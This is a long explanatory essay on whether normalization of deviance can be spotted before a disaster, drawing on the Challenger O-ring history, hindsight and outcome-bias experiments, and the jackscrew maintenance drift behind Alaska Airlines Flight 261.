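# Can normalization of deviance be identified before a disaster?

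## What is normalization of deviance, and what would count as identifying it early?

Normalization of deviance occurs when people in an organisation gradually come to accept signs of danger as normal, even though those signs depart from an expected standard. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Researchers have since applied the idea to hospitals, oil refineries, nuclear plants and aviation, and critics now apply it to companies that develop artificial intelligence. In the best-known cases, the diagnosis came after a disaster. Whether anyone can make it sooner depends a good deal on what the diagnosis must include.

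Vaughan's definition is narrower than the popular one and excludes mere sloppiness. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) uses "normalized" to mean that engineers and managers, in official decisions, considered information they had first treated as a signal of potential danger and reinterpreted it as acceptable. Her definition therefore requires a prior expectation, an observation that contradicts it, and a formal decision to accept the result.

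### The booster seals

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments to keep hot gas inside. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Neither expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, but NASA kept flying. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure, and three months later NASA waived its requirement for a working backup. When erosion turned up again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and cited a laboratory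 test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA approved the next flight on that basis, accepting that some erosion might occur. In 1985 nearly every flight came back with damaged seals.

The forecast for the night of January 27, 1986, was very cold, and that evening Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Marshall's managers attacked the analysis, Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation, and the shuttle lifted off the next morning at 36°F (2°C), as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. A joint in the right booster failed to seal.

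Vaughan eventually concluded that the disaster resulted from mistake, not misconduct. She had begun with the public's view, that managers broke safety rules to keep to a schedule, because she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she checked the three most controversial apparent rule violations against NASA's own procedures, found that the actions complied, and abandoned her hypothesis in the thirteenth month of the project. People at NASA and Thiokol had conformed to the launch procedures, to a demand for quantitative proof, and to a schedule on which funding from Congress depended. The Thiokol engineers who objected the night before the launch had recommended flying in previous years.

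The Presidential Commission's record does not fully fit this account. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle because of the seals, then waived it for every flight that followed. NASA's rules required Marshall to report such constraints to the next level of management, but apparently nobody there knew of this one. Vaughan's statement that managers followed every launch decision rule is therefore open to challenge. Her concept holds either way, because an organisation can follow all its procedures and still end up accepting damage that its designers had ruled out.

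"Deviance" can refer here to the hardware or to the people. The hardware deviated from its specification, and the engineers themselves recorded this as an "anomaly". Outsiders later judged whether the people were deviant. Vaughan told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that conduct that looks objectively deviant from outside can become normal to those inside. Much of the later literature drops the distinction between hardware and people. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), which drew on 33 papers, describes people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures, suffer no bad consequence, and lose their sense of the risk. A nurse who stops double-checking doses fits that description, but on Vaughan's account the booster engineers do not. This matters for early identification because an auditor who searched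 NASA's files in 1985 only for broken rules could have missed the problem.

### How the signals looked at the time

Every shuttle came back with some damage, so a problem was not in itself alarming. Vaughan argues that, in that setting, the warnings about the seals came in three forms that were easy to discount.

Some signals were mixed. Engineers would find damage, trace it to a cause such as a piece of lint on a ring, correct it, and then see several flights return without damage. Others were weak, meaning hard to interpret or so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. In January 1985 a shuttle stood on the pad through three nights of about 20°F, and after its flight engineers found that hot gas had got past a primary ring. They suspected the cold, but they had no proof, other causes were involved, and such a run of cold nights seemed unlikely to recur in Florida. Roger Boisjoly, one of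 the Thiokol engineers who later opposed the launch, recalled "no scramble to get temperature data". By the middle of that year the signals had become routine. NASA had adopted a procedure to make sure the rings were in the right position, knowing that it made erosion more likely, so engineers took repeated erosion as confirmation that they understood the joint.

In hindsight, the same events looked like a clear progression. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) covers the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the vehicle, another defect that NASA had long tolerated. In a chapter of the report, Vaughan compares NASA's "experience base" to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold each larger deviation. She also rejects the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison, made during the Challenger investigation,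 of the launches to Russian roulette. Someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill, but the people approving launches one at a time did not see their decision that way.

Vaughan argues in *System Effects*, her comparison of the two accidents, that both might have been prevented, because each problem developed over years in which somebody could have stepped in. She also warns in the same chapter that normalization makes gradual change hard to detect until it is too late, so both sides of the later argument can quote her.

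That argument relies on a few terms from psychology and safety research. Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once they know it. It makes the cold launch of January 1985 look like an unmistakable warning. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as that January flight, on which heat reached a backup ring for the first time.

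### Three different claims

A person who says "this organisation is normalizing deviance" may be making any of three claims, and they call for different evidence.

The most modest claim is the shift claim, that the organisation now accepts what its original standard would have rejected. The original standard is the limit or expectation it wrote down before experience began to loosen it. This claim can be tested before any accident by comparing two dated documents. For the booster seals, both existed by the end of March 1984. In 1977, NASA required in writing that systems be able to sustain a failure and still complete the mission safely, but it waived this requirement for the joint in March 1983. A year later, the readiness review accepted possible erosion in a design that had allowed for none. An outsider with those papers could have established the shift 22 months before the disaster. The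 first step would have been hard to find, because Marshall did not enter the 1981 erosion in its problem-tracking system that year or the next. In 1986, after the disaster, Mulloy agreed with a commissioner's suggestion that the criteria for flight had risen along with the experience of erosion, but the earlier documents are enough to establish the shift without his testimony.

A shift can also be sensible, because engineers sometimes learn from flights that the original limit was too strict. The warrant claim therefore adds that the evidence available at the time did not justify the shift. The opposite is sound updating, which means changing a belief or standard by as much as the evidence supports and no more.

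NASA did have evidence: the calculated maximum erosion of 0.090 inches and the test at 0.095, a margin of about 5 percent. Then in June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April and found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The backup ring had eroded too. Mulloy said the calculation assumed a ring that had sealed, and this one never had. He said the putty in the joint had probably hidden a faulty seal during an earlier low-pressure leak test, and that testing at higher pressure would prevent a repeat. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Presidential Commission, asked whether the failure of the analysis for one joint should have made the analysis for the others suspect. It was a good question, and someone could have asked it in July 1985, because it doesn't depend on knowing what happened to Challenger.

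The evidence on temperature is harder to judge fairly, because we already know that cold destroyed the shuttle and so we know to sort the flights by temperature. The Presidential Commission pointed out that all four flights with joint temperatures at or below 63°F had heat damage to the seals between segments, compared with three of the twenty warmer flights. The pattern holds even without the last of the four cold flights, which flew only sixteen days before Challenger. But sorting the same flights by leak-test pressure also reveals a striking pattern. Only one seal between segments was damaged in the first nine flights, but more than half of the missions had problems after NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers in 1985 therefore had reason to suspect both temperature and pressure. Thiokol's bench tests are better evidence, because they varied temperature directly.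 At 100°F, a compressed ring kept contact with the metal as the joint opened; at 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds; at 50°F, it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the test ended. Thiokol had those results by early June 1985, almost eight months before the launch.

Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argued in *Challenger* that repeated success changes what decision-makers believe about the odds of the next success. Some change is reasonable, and its size can be calculated. If every flight had a one-in-thirty chance of losing the shuttle, NASA's run of 24 successes would still happen about 44 percent of the time ((29/30)^24). With a risk of one in a thousand, it would happen about 98 percent of the time. The record therefore favoured the lower risk by only a little more than two to one, which is weak support for treating the shuttle as routine transport.

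The accident claim, that the shift will lead to a disaster, is the strongest. It is a forecast, and before the event it can rest only on indirect evidence, such as the size of the remaining margin, the consequences of a failure, and what happened to other organisations in a similar position. Boisjoly warned in writing, six months ahead, that the company risked losing a flight. Nobody could confirm the warning until a shuttle was lost, and one more safe flight would not have refuted it. Vaughan notes that NASA could have launched Challenger that same afternoon, when forecasters expected between 40 and 50 degrees. If it had, and the crew had come home, the accident claim would have looked foolish, but the evidence from the 1983 waiver, the 1984 review and the ring with 0.171 inches missing would not have changed.

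Much of the disagreement over early identification comes from confusing these claims. Someone documents a shift and predicts a catastrophe. A critic answers, correctly, that nobody could have known about the catastrophe, but then writes as though that also disproved the shift. Outcome bias leads people to conclude from an accident that the earlier decisions were unwarranted. NASA made the reverse mistake when it took each safe return as proof that the last decision had been sound. The Presidential Commission described an agency accepting more risk because it "got away with it last time". Vaughan's two remarks also stop looking contradictory once the claims are separated. The documents that would support a shift claim were in NASA's files for years, but the people who added to them one flight at a time did not see where they were heading.

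Each claim therefore needs its own test. Comparing written standards with later waivers can show whether a shift took place. Judging whether the shift was warranted means reconstructing what people knew at the time, and experiments can measure how much knowing the outcome distorts that reconstruction. Testing the accident claim requires a count of the organisations that relaxed a standard in the same way and came to no harm, which disaster inquiries almost never collect.

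## How much does knowing the outcome change the judgment of a decision?

Anyone who now asks whether NASA had good reason to accept damaged seals already knows what happened to Challenger. Psychologists have measured how much this knowledge affects judgment by giving people the same facts and changing only the outcome. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who writes about how organisations drift toward accidents, cites hindsight bias when he argues against judging past decisions from outside. The experiments support part of his argument, but they also weaken the case of organisations that point to a good safety record.

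### How likely the outcome seemed

In Israel, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known early experiments on this question, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the 1975 paper that reported them. More than 360 students read short passages about events they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage, while others also read a sentence stating how the event had ended. Fischhoff gave different students different endings, so most were false.

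In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students without an ending gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2 percent. Students who read that the Gurkas had won gave that ending 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among students without an ending. Students who read either version of a stalemate also gave that version a higher probability. The probabilities that students gave to the endings they had read add up to about 171 percent, although at most one of the four endings could have happened.

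On average, reading an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the increase was proportionally larger for endings that had seemed improbable. This is a particular problem when judging disasters, which usually seem improbable beforehand.

The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The Gurka passage included the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.8 out of 7 on average, against 4.1 for those who believed the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A history of normalization depends largely on judging importance in hindsight, because its writer has to pick out the signals that mattered from years of ordinary trouble.

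Some revision is legitimate, since an outcome can teach people something about the situation that produced it. But knowing the outcome shouldn't change their estimate of what they would have thought without knowing it. Fischhoff asked 80 more students for that estimate, and on average they still overestimated the probability of the reported ending by 9.2 points. In another experiment, with 94 students, some guessed the answers of people who had not known the ending, which is close to what an accident inquiry does. They overestimated the probability by 8.7 points.

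FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat this work, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) found the bias again with 890 participants. The other two attempts failed, including a preregistered one by Seda and colleagues (2025), who concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The figure of 10.8 points therefore describes Fischhoff's students and passages and is unsuitable as a standard correction for accident reports.

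### From probability to blame

A shift of ten points might leave most verdicts unchanged. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested this with a case in which the verdict depended on the probability of a flood. In the study, 76 Stanford undergraduates heard a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter. If ice or debris jammed under the bridge, the river could flood, and an operator could prevent the flood by raising the bridge.

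The students had to apply a rule from American negligence law, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the city should hire the operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

Twenty-five students heard the evidence presented as a planning meeting, before any flood. Six, or 24 percent, chose to hire the operator. Another 26 heard nearly identical testimony presented as a trial. In their version, the city had decided not to hire the operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery. They were told to judge by the information available when the city made its decision. Fifteen, or 57.7 percent, held the city liable.

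That is a large effect, but the groups were small, and a conventional 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 59 percentage points. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial also encourages people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. The case was also close, with a meteorologist testifying that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous sixty years, or about 8 percent. Knowing the outcome can probably change more verdicts in a close case than in one where the evidence strongly favors one side.

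The students in the trial could condemn the city because a flood now seemed more probable. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether knowing the outcome would still bias people who had been told the probabilities. They asked 20 undergraduates to rate a set of medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician chose surgery for a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8 percent of patients. The undergraduates rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

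Across all the matched cases, ratings were on average 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success, though in 46 percent of the pairs the two ratings were the same. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said it should not, even though their own ratings showed the bias, and one was unsure.

Readers of a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew something the description left out, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with simple gambles. They told 40 students that a fair roulette wheel decided each one. In one case, a man could take a certain $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his choice to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he received $200 either way.

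Outcome bias has held up better than Fischhoff's result in the available replications. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication of the medical experiment with 692 people online, which again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

Specialists also judge the same care more harshly when the injury is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. They wrote a second version of each case that described identical care but changed the injury from temporary to permanent, or from permanent to temporary. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to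 permanent, and rose by 28 points with the opposite change.

These results are most relevant to accident inquiries, which also depend on experts reviewing work in their own field. But Caplan and colleagues asked the anesthesiologists for a personal judgment of reasonable and prudent practice, without a written criterion, which left a lot of room for the outcome to influence the answer. In six of the 21 pairs, changing the injury made no significant difference to their judgments.

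### What reduces the bias

Telling people to ignore the outcome does very little. The students whom Fischhoff asked to disregard the ending overestimated by 9.2 points, compared with 10.8 for those not asked, a difference small enough to be chance. Kamin and Rachlinski tried stronger instructions on another 25 students. The judge in the recording warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently, and the city's lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had occurred. Of these students, 56.0 percent still held the city liable, compared with 57.7 percent of those who heard no warnings.

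Kamin and Rachlinski's review found that urging people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers and explaining hindsight bias to them had all failed to reduce it. Methods that made people do some work, such as writing down reasons why a different outcome could have occurred, helped somewhat. Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that their own students had heard the advice but not followed it. Conklin's *I Knew It All Along* (2022) is more optimistic about courtrooms and describes an instruction to jurors as promising.

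Hiding the outcome from reviewers is the more dependable remedy. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, advises hospitals to do this when they classify diagnostic mistakes, and to have an independent panel assess the process of care against structured criteria. This is difficult in court, because jurors can guess from the lawsuit that something went wrong, and nearly impossible for a famous disaster. An investigator could still disguise the file, or mix it with files from projects that ended well, and ask reviewers which ones worry them.

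Judgments written down before the event don't need this treatment, but people's memories of those judgments do. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

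Knowing the outcome can change how people remember their earlier views. In the Challenger case, this is a reason to trust Roger Boisjoly's written warning of July 1985 more than anyone's later account of having been worried.

### When nothing goes wrong

A good outcome can affect how people judge a decision even when the outcome was due to luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants including students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, to failure, or to a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. They rated the manager who had a near miss much like the one who succeeded, and both quite differently from the one who failed.

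Giving a lucky manager a better rating than an unlucky one is unfair, but the larger danger is that a near miss can lead people to take more risk. In further experiments, participants who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than those who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that sound reasoning does not explain this well, even though surviving a hazard is some evidence that the hazard is small. People felt safer after a near miss but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure, and an unchanged estimate cannot justify taking more risk.

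A near miss can also be evidence that the danger is greater than people thought. On the January 1985 shuttle flight, gas got past the primary O-ring in the booster joint. This was direct evidence that the seal could fail, and it should have weighed more than the shuttle's safe return, which was weak evidence that the joint was safe.

A near miss does not always reassure people, however. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people made riskier decisions when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Their studies covered hurricane evacuation, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. An article on PreventionWeb, a United Nations disaster-risk site, explains that people can take the same near miss as proof that a threat is serious or that it is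 irrelevant. "The backup ring held" and "the primary ring failed" are both accurate reports of the January flight, but a manager who heard only one could be misled.

Organisations have some control over how people judge near misses. In later experiments, messages that emphasised accountability and the importance of the project made both business students and NASA managers examine near misses more critically. If an organisation records every safe return as a success, its people will tend to examine near misses less critically.

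Outcome knowledge therefore distorts judgment in both directions. Baron and Hershey's students rated the same decision differently depending on the outcome, and Caplan's anesthesiologists did the same with identical care. If the quality of a decision does not depend on luck, at least one rating in each pair must be wrong. Neither experiment included a group that judged without knowing any outcome, so we can't tell how much of the gap was undeserved blame and how much was undeserved credit, and we have no reason to assume it was all blame.

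An organisation that invokes hindsight bias after an accident has to apply the same reasoning to its record before the accident. Anyone who argues that the loss of Challenger does not prove the launch decision was unreasonable cannot use the 24 earlier shuttle returns as proof that those launch decisions were reasonable. The same applies to OpenAI, which has also appealed to hindsight over a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

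In practice, undeserved credit for a good outcome is harder to correct than undeserved blame for a bad one. Baron and Hershey observe that governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. An accident brings in outsiders, although they may judge too harshly. If anyone reviews a safe flight, it is usually the people who approved it, and they carry their conclusion into the next decision.

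Outcomes can still be evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that the results of a long series of similar decisions reveal something about the risk, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck reveals something about the deck. They also accept that a bad result can justify suspicion when a reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew, and they give space-shuttle accidents as an example. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically whether an outcome is evidence of the quality of the decision behind it. Suspicion after a bad outcome is a good reason to examine the records, but the records must then support any criticism without relying on the outcome.

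### What the experiments cannot rule out

At Kamin and Rachlinski's planning meeting, six of the 25 students (24 percent) wanted to hire the operator without having heard of any flood. Among the students who were told of a flood, 57.7 percent blamed the city. Critics of hindsight tend to quote the second figure and leave out the first. If the groups were otherwise alike, and if hearing of a flood never made anyone less critical of the city, then about four in ten of the students who blamed the city would have objected beforehand too, and the rest blamed it only because they knew of the flood. When someone criticizes a decision only after an accident, we can't tell from the criticism alone whether they would have objected beforehand.

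The experiment also does not establish that the majority at the planning meeting was right. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may have a "foresight bias", underestimating the likelihood of whatever has not happened yet. If so, some of the gap would come from complacency before the flood instead of distortion after it. The experiment cannot separate the two, because an invented river has no true flood rate to compare with the students' estimates. Dillon and Tinsley's results make complacency a serious possibility, at least for people who have already had a lucky escape.

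The planning meeting is also a reason to be cautious about treating every early warning as proof of fault. The students in all three groups heard that the city's disaster commission had described the flood risk in a memorandum and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. Even so, three quarters of those who judged before the flood thought the operator was not worth the money. After a real accident, a document like that would probably be the main evidence against the city. It shows that somebody saw the danger, but whether the city was wrong to accept the risk depends on the costs and probabilities.

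None of these experiments included an organisation that had written down a limit and then relaxed it. Their participants estimated probabilities or rated the quality of decisions, so the results apply to the warrant claim and the accident claim. The shift claim is less vulnerable to hindsight, because knowing what happened in 1986 cannot change the date or wording of NASA's 1983 waiver for the backup seal.

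Knowing the outcome can still affect which waiver people look for. Fischhoff's students judged different facts relevant once they had read an ending, and an investigator who knows that a seal failed will read the paperwork on seals first. That paperwork may look damning only because nobody has read the rest. To check, the investigator would have to examine the other requirements NASA waived in the same years, including those for parts that never failed.

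## Why do drift theorists say that deviance appears only afterwards?

Reading every waiver in NASA's files would correct for one effect of hindsight, but some safety researchers see a more basic problem. They think people making decisions before an accident have no standard that would mark those decisions as deviant. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker prefers the term "drift into failure", meaning a slow movement toward the edge of safe operation through small steps that each made sense at the time.

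Drift theorists start from local rationality, the principle that people's decisions made sense given the goals, knowledge and attention they had at the time. Organisations also revise their standards as they gain experience, so there is no fixed line to cross. The resulting conduct looks like normal work, so nobody reports it as an incident, and nobody knows where safe operation ends until something fails. If all this is right, only someone looking back from outside can call the conduct deviant. Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, applies this to Vaughan's concept, describing normalization of deviance as an apparent insensitivity to evidence that could have looked damning "from the position of retrospective outsider".

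### The jackscrew on Alaska Airlines flight 261

Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific off California on January 31, 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The airplane was an MD-83, a model derived from the Douglas DC-9 of 1965. Its pilots raised or lowered the nose partly by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on top of the tail. A motor turned a long steel screw, the jackscrew, inside a bronze nut, which moved the front of the stabilizer up or down. The nut was softer than the screw, so its threads wore away first. Mechanics had to grease the threads regularly and, at longer intervals, measure the "end play", the looseness between screw and nut, to find out how worn the nut was. On Flight 261 the nut's remaining threads sheared off, and the pilots lost control.

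In Dekker's account, the greasing interval grew from 300 flight hours to 2,550, and the interval between wear checks grew from 2,500 to 9,550. His main source is the 2002 accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes. That report gives the same final intervals for Alaska Airlines but different starting ones.

| Year | Greasing interval (flight hours) | Wear-check interval (flight hours) |
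|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | no change listed |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | no change listed |
| 1994 | 1,600 | no change listed |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

The 300-hour figure comes from a standard Douglas wrote for the DC-9 in 1964. Alaska never used it, and Douglas's own maintenance plans for airlines recommended 600 to 900 hours. Alaska shortened its interval to 500 hours in 1987, but Dekker says it rose to 1,000 that year. The 2,500 hours was the interval between Alaska's major inspections in 1985. Mechanics measured wear at every second inspection, so the interval between wear checks started at 5,000 hours. Dekker suggests that before 1985 a missed 2,500-hour check could have counted as an incident, but Alaska had flown MD-80s only since June 1984, and the NTSB lists no such requirement.

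In the corrected figures, the greasing interval still grew fivefold from its shortest value, and the wear-check interval nearly doubled. But the correction matters for the argument, because the size of a drift depends on where one starts counting. Dekker started from a written standard that he found in the files.

### Did each step make sense?

This case offers better evidence for local rationality than Dekker gives. In 1991 the manufacturer, by then called McDonnell Douglas, published a survey of 21 airlines, which the NTSB reproduces. The DC-9 operators greased the jackscrew every 1,329 hours on average and reported 0.0011 inches of wear per 1,000 hours. The MD-80 operators greased it more often, every 804 hours, and reported slightly more wear, 0.0013 inches. Averages can hide a few badly worn nuts, but an engineer who read these could have concluded in good faith that longer intervals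 did little harm. In 1996 the manufacturer issued new guidance that allowed 3,600 hours between greasings, well above Alaska's interval of 2,550. The airline's inspector at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepted the extension on this basis.

For the earlier steps, however, local rationality is an assumption. The investigators could not determine what information, if any, Alaska had offered to justify the greasing extensions of 1988, 1991 and 1994, so nobody can say whether those decisions made sense on the evidence available at the time.

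The recorded reasons from 1996 are thin. The group that wrote the new 3,600-hour guidance had not considered the old recommendation of 600 to 900 hours or consulted the design engineers. The jackscrew wear check became less frequent because Alaska wanted more time between its major inspections, and it sent the FAA the maintenance histories of five airplanes from a fleet of about forty. The airline saw from those histories that two other lubrication jobs should not wait longer, and it kept them on a shorter schedule. Nobody looked separately at the wear check, and its interval grew with the rest.

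The maintenance histories could hardly have revealed the problem, because mechanics did not have to record the wear they measured as long as it was within limits. If a nut was wearing quickly, the records would not show it until the wear exceeded the limit. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, objects that the airline and the regulator had apparently treated this lack of significant history as enough reason to check less often.

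The investigators wrote their findings after 88 people had died, so the hindsight experiments are a reason to treat them with caution. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports that the board found the FAA had repeatedly allowed the extensions "without good reason". A board that had met in 1999, before the crash, might have worded this more gently. But the crash did not change whether anyone had analysed the jackscrew before the 1996 extension.

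Local rationality can explain why sensible people made a decision without showing that the evidence supported it, because busy people with partial information can find a weak argument reasonable. If the principle covers every choice that seemed sensible to the person making it, it covers both sound updating and careless extrapolation, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

### Standards that keep moving

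Dekker argues that rules change as experience accumulates, and that any rule that stays fixed soon becomes useless or out of date. The history of the jackscrew's greasing intervals partly supports this. From 1964 to 2000, the manufacturer and the FAA between them gave four different intervals: 300 to 350 hours, 600 to 900, 3,600, and, after the crash, 650. In late 1996, someone who checked Alaska's greasing against the latest guidance would have found nothing wrong.

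Only one of those answers applied at a time, though, and for eight years it called for more frequent greasing than Alaska was doing. The airline's greasing interval passed the 900-hour limit in 1988. In September 1991 the manufacturer sent operators its survey results with a reminder to grease every 600 hours, and the NTSB confirmed that Alaska's maintenance department received it. Alaska was then greasing every 1,200 hours, and three years later it extended the interval to 1,600.

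In 1996, the wear check still had an outside marker, the manufacturer's recommendation of a check every 30 months or every 7,000 to 7,200 flight hours (depending on the version of its guidance), whichever came first. Alaska adopted the 30 months without the limit on hours. This lengthened its interval from 26 months to 30, an increase of 15 percent. But Alaska had also begun flying its airplanes more, so the hours between checks rose by about half, to roughly a third more than the manufacturer recommended. According to the NTSB, no other US airline had dropped the limit on hours. Anyone who compared Alaska's schedule with the manufacturer's or a competitor's could have established the shift claim more than three years before the crash.

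Dekker also writes that nobody broke any rules. That seems right for the intervals, since the manufacturer's figures were recommendations and the FAA had agreed to the changes. But in 1997 Alaska switched to a different jackscrew grease without the signatures and internal approval that its own procedures required. Laboratory tests for the NTSB later found that the new grease protected the metal at least as well as the old. So the clearest breach of procedure in the case probably did no harm, while the approved extensions contributed to the crash. An auditor looking only for broken rules would have reached the wrong finding, as at NASA in 1985.

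### Work that nobody reports

Dekker is most persuasive about the mechanics' working conditions. At San Francisco, they usually greased the jackscrew in the evening, outside the hangar, standing in the basket of a lift truck, sometimes in the rain. They reached in through an opening so small that a hand blocked the view of the part. The man who last greased the accident airplane used a headlamp. People don't file incident reports about conditions they face every time they do a job. Dekker concludes that accidents in very safe industries follow from normal work rather than from a series of smaller incidents, so collecting more incident reports will do little to prevent the next disaster.

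Scott Snook studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. He described a similar process, which he called practical drift, in which local practice slowly moves away from written procedure as each unit adapts to its own circumstances. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued earlier that people in complex systems take warnings for background noise and understand them only after an accident.

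However, a visitor can still see work that nobody reports. Practical drift is a gap between a written procedure and what people do, so someone who has the procedure can look for it. Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas, told the NTSB that greasing the jackscrew properly takes about four and a half person-hours, including opening and closing the access panels. The mechanic who did the last greasing thought it took about an hour. When investigators asked how he decided he had pumped in enough grease, he replied, "I don't." An auditor could have timed the job and asked the same question in 1998.

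Staff at Alaska recognized one warning when it appeared. On September 27, 1997, at the airline's Oakland base, a mechanic and an inspector measured the end play on the airplane that later crashed and found 0.040 inches, exactly the limit for replacing the part. The planned action on their non-routine work card was to replace the nut. The airline had no spare in stock, and in notes passed from shift to shift, staff began to doubt that the airplane would leave on time. Three days later a lead mechanic crossed out the replacement and ordered a new measurement. The result was 0.033 inches, five times in a row, and the airplane went back into service.

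The lead mechanic later told investigators that his colleagues should never have written the card, because 0.040 was within limits. He was right about the limit, which had been 0.040 since 1967 and which nobody at Alaska had loosened. But the time before anyone would measure that nut again had grown longer. Two people thought the reading was serious enough to stop for, and they wrote that down 28 months before the crash. Their card weakens the claim that nobody inside the airline could see anything unusual, though it also shows how easily people can use a formal limit to settle an argument it was not designed to settle.

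### An unknown boundary

Drift theorists take their idea of a safety boundary from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. In a passage that Dekker quotes, Rasmussen and Inge Svedung attribute accidents to "a systematic migration of organizational behavior toward accidents" under pressure to cut costs in a competitive market. This pressure works because savings are easier to see than lost safety. An airline that greases a part less often immediately saves a measurable amount of time and money. The safety it gives up is hard to measure, and every uneventful flight seems to confirm that it gave up nothing. People can therefore approach the boundary for years without learning where it is.

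In the Alaska case, nobody knew before the crash how much wear was dangerous. An FAA engineer testified that regulators had never analysed wear as a possible cause of failure in such a part, because the data did not exist. A Boeing manager testified that a nut worn to 0.080 inches, twice the limit, would still be five times stronger than the largest load it was designed to carry. The NTSB worked out only after the crash that the threads begin to give way at about 0.093 inches. Given what engineers believed in 1997, a reading of 0.040 inches was far from dangerous.

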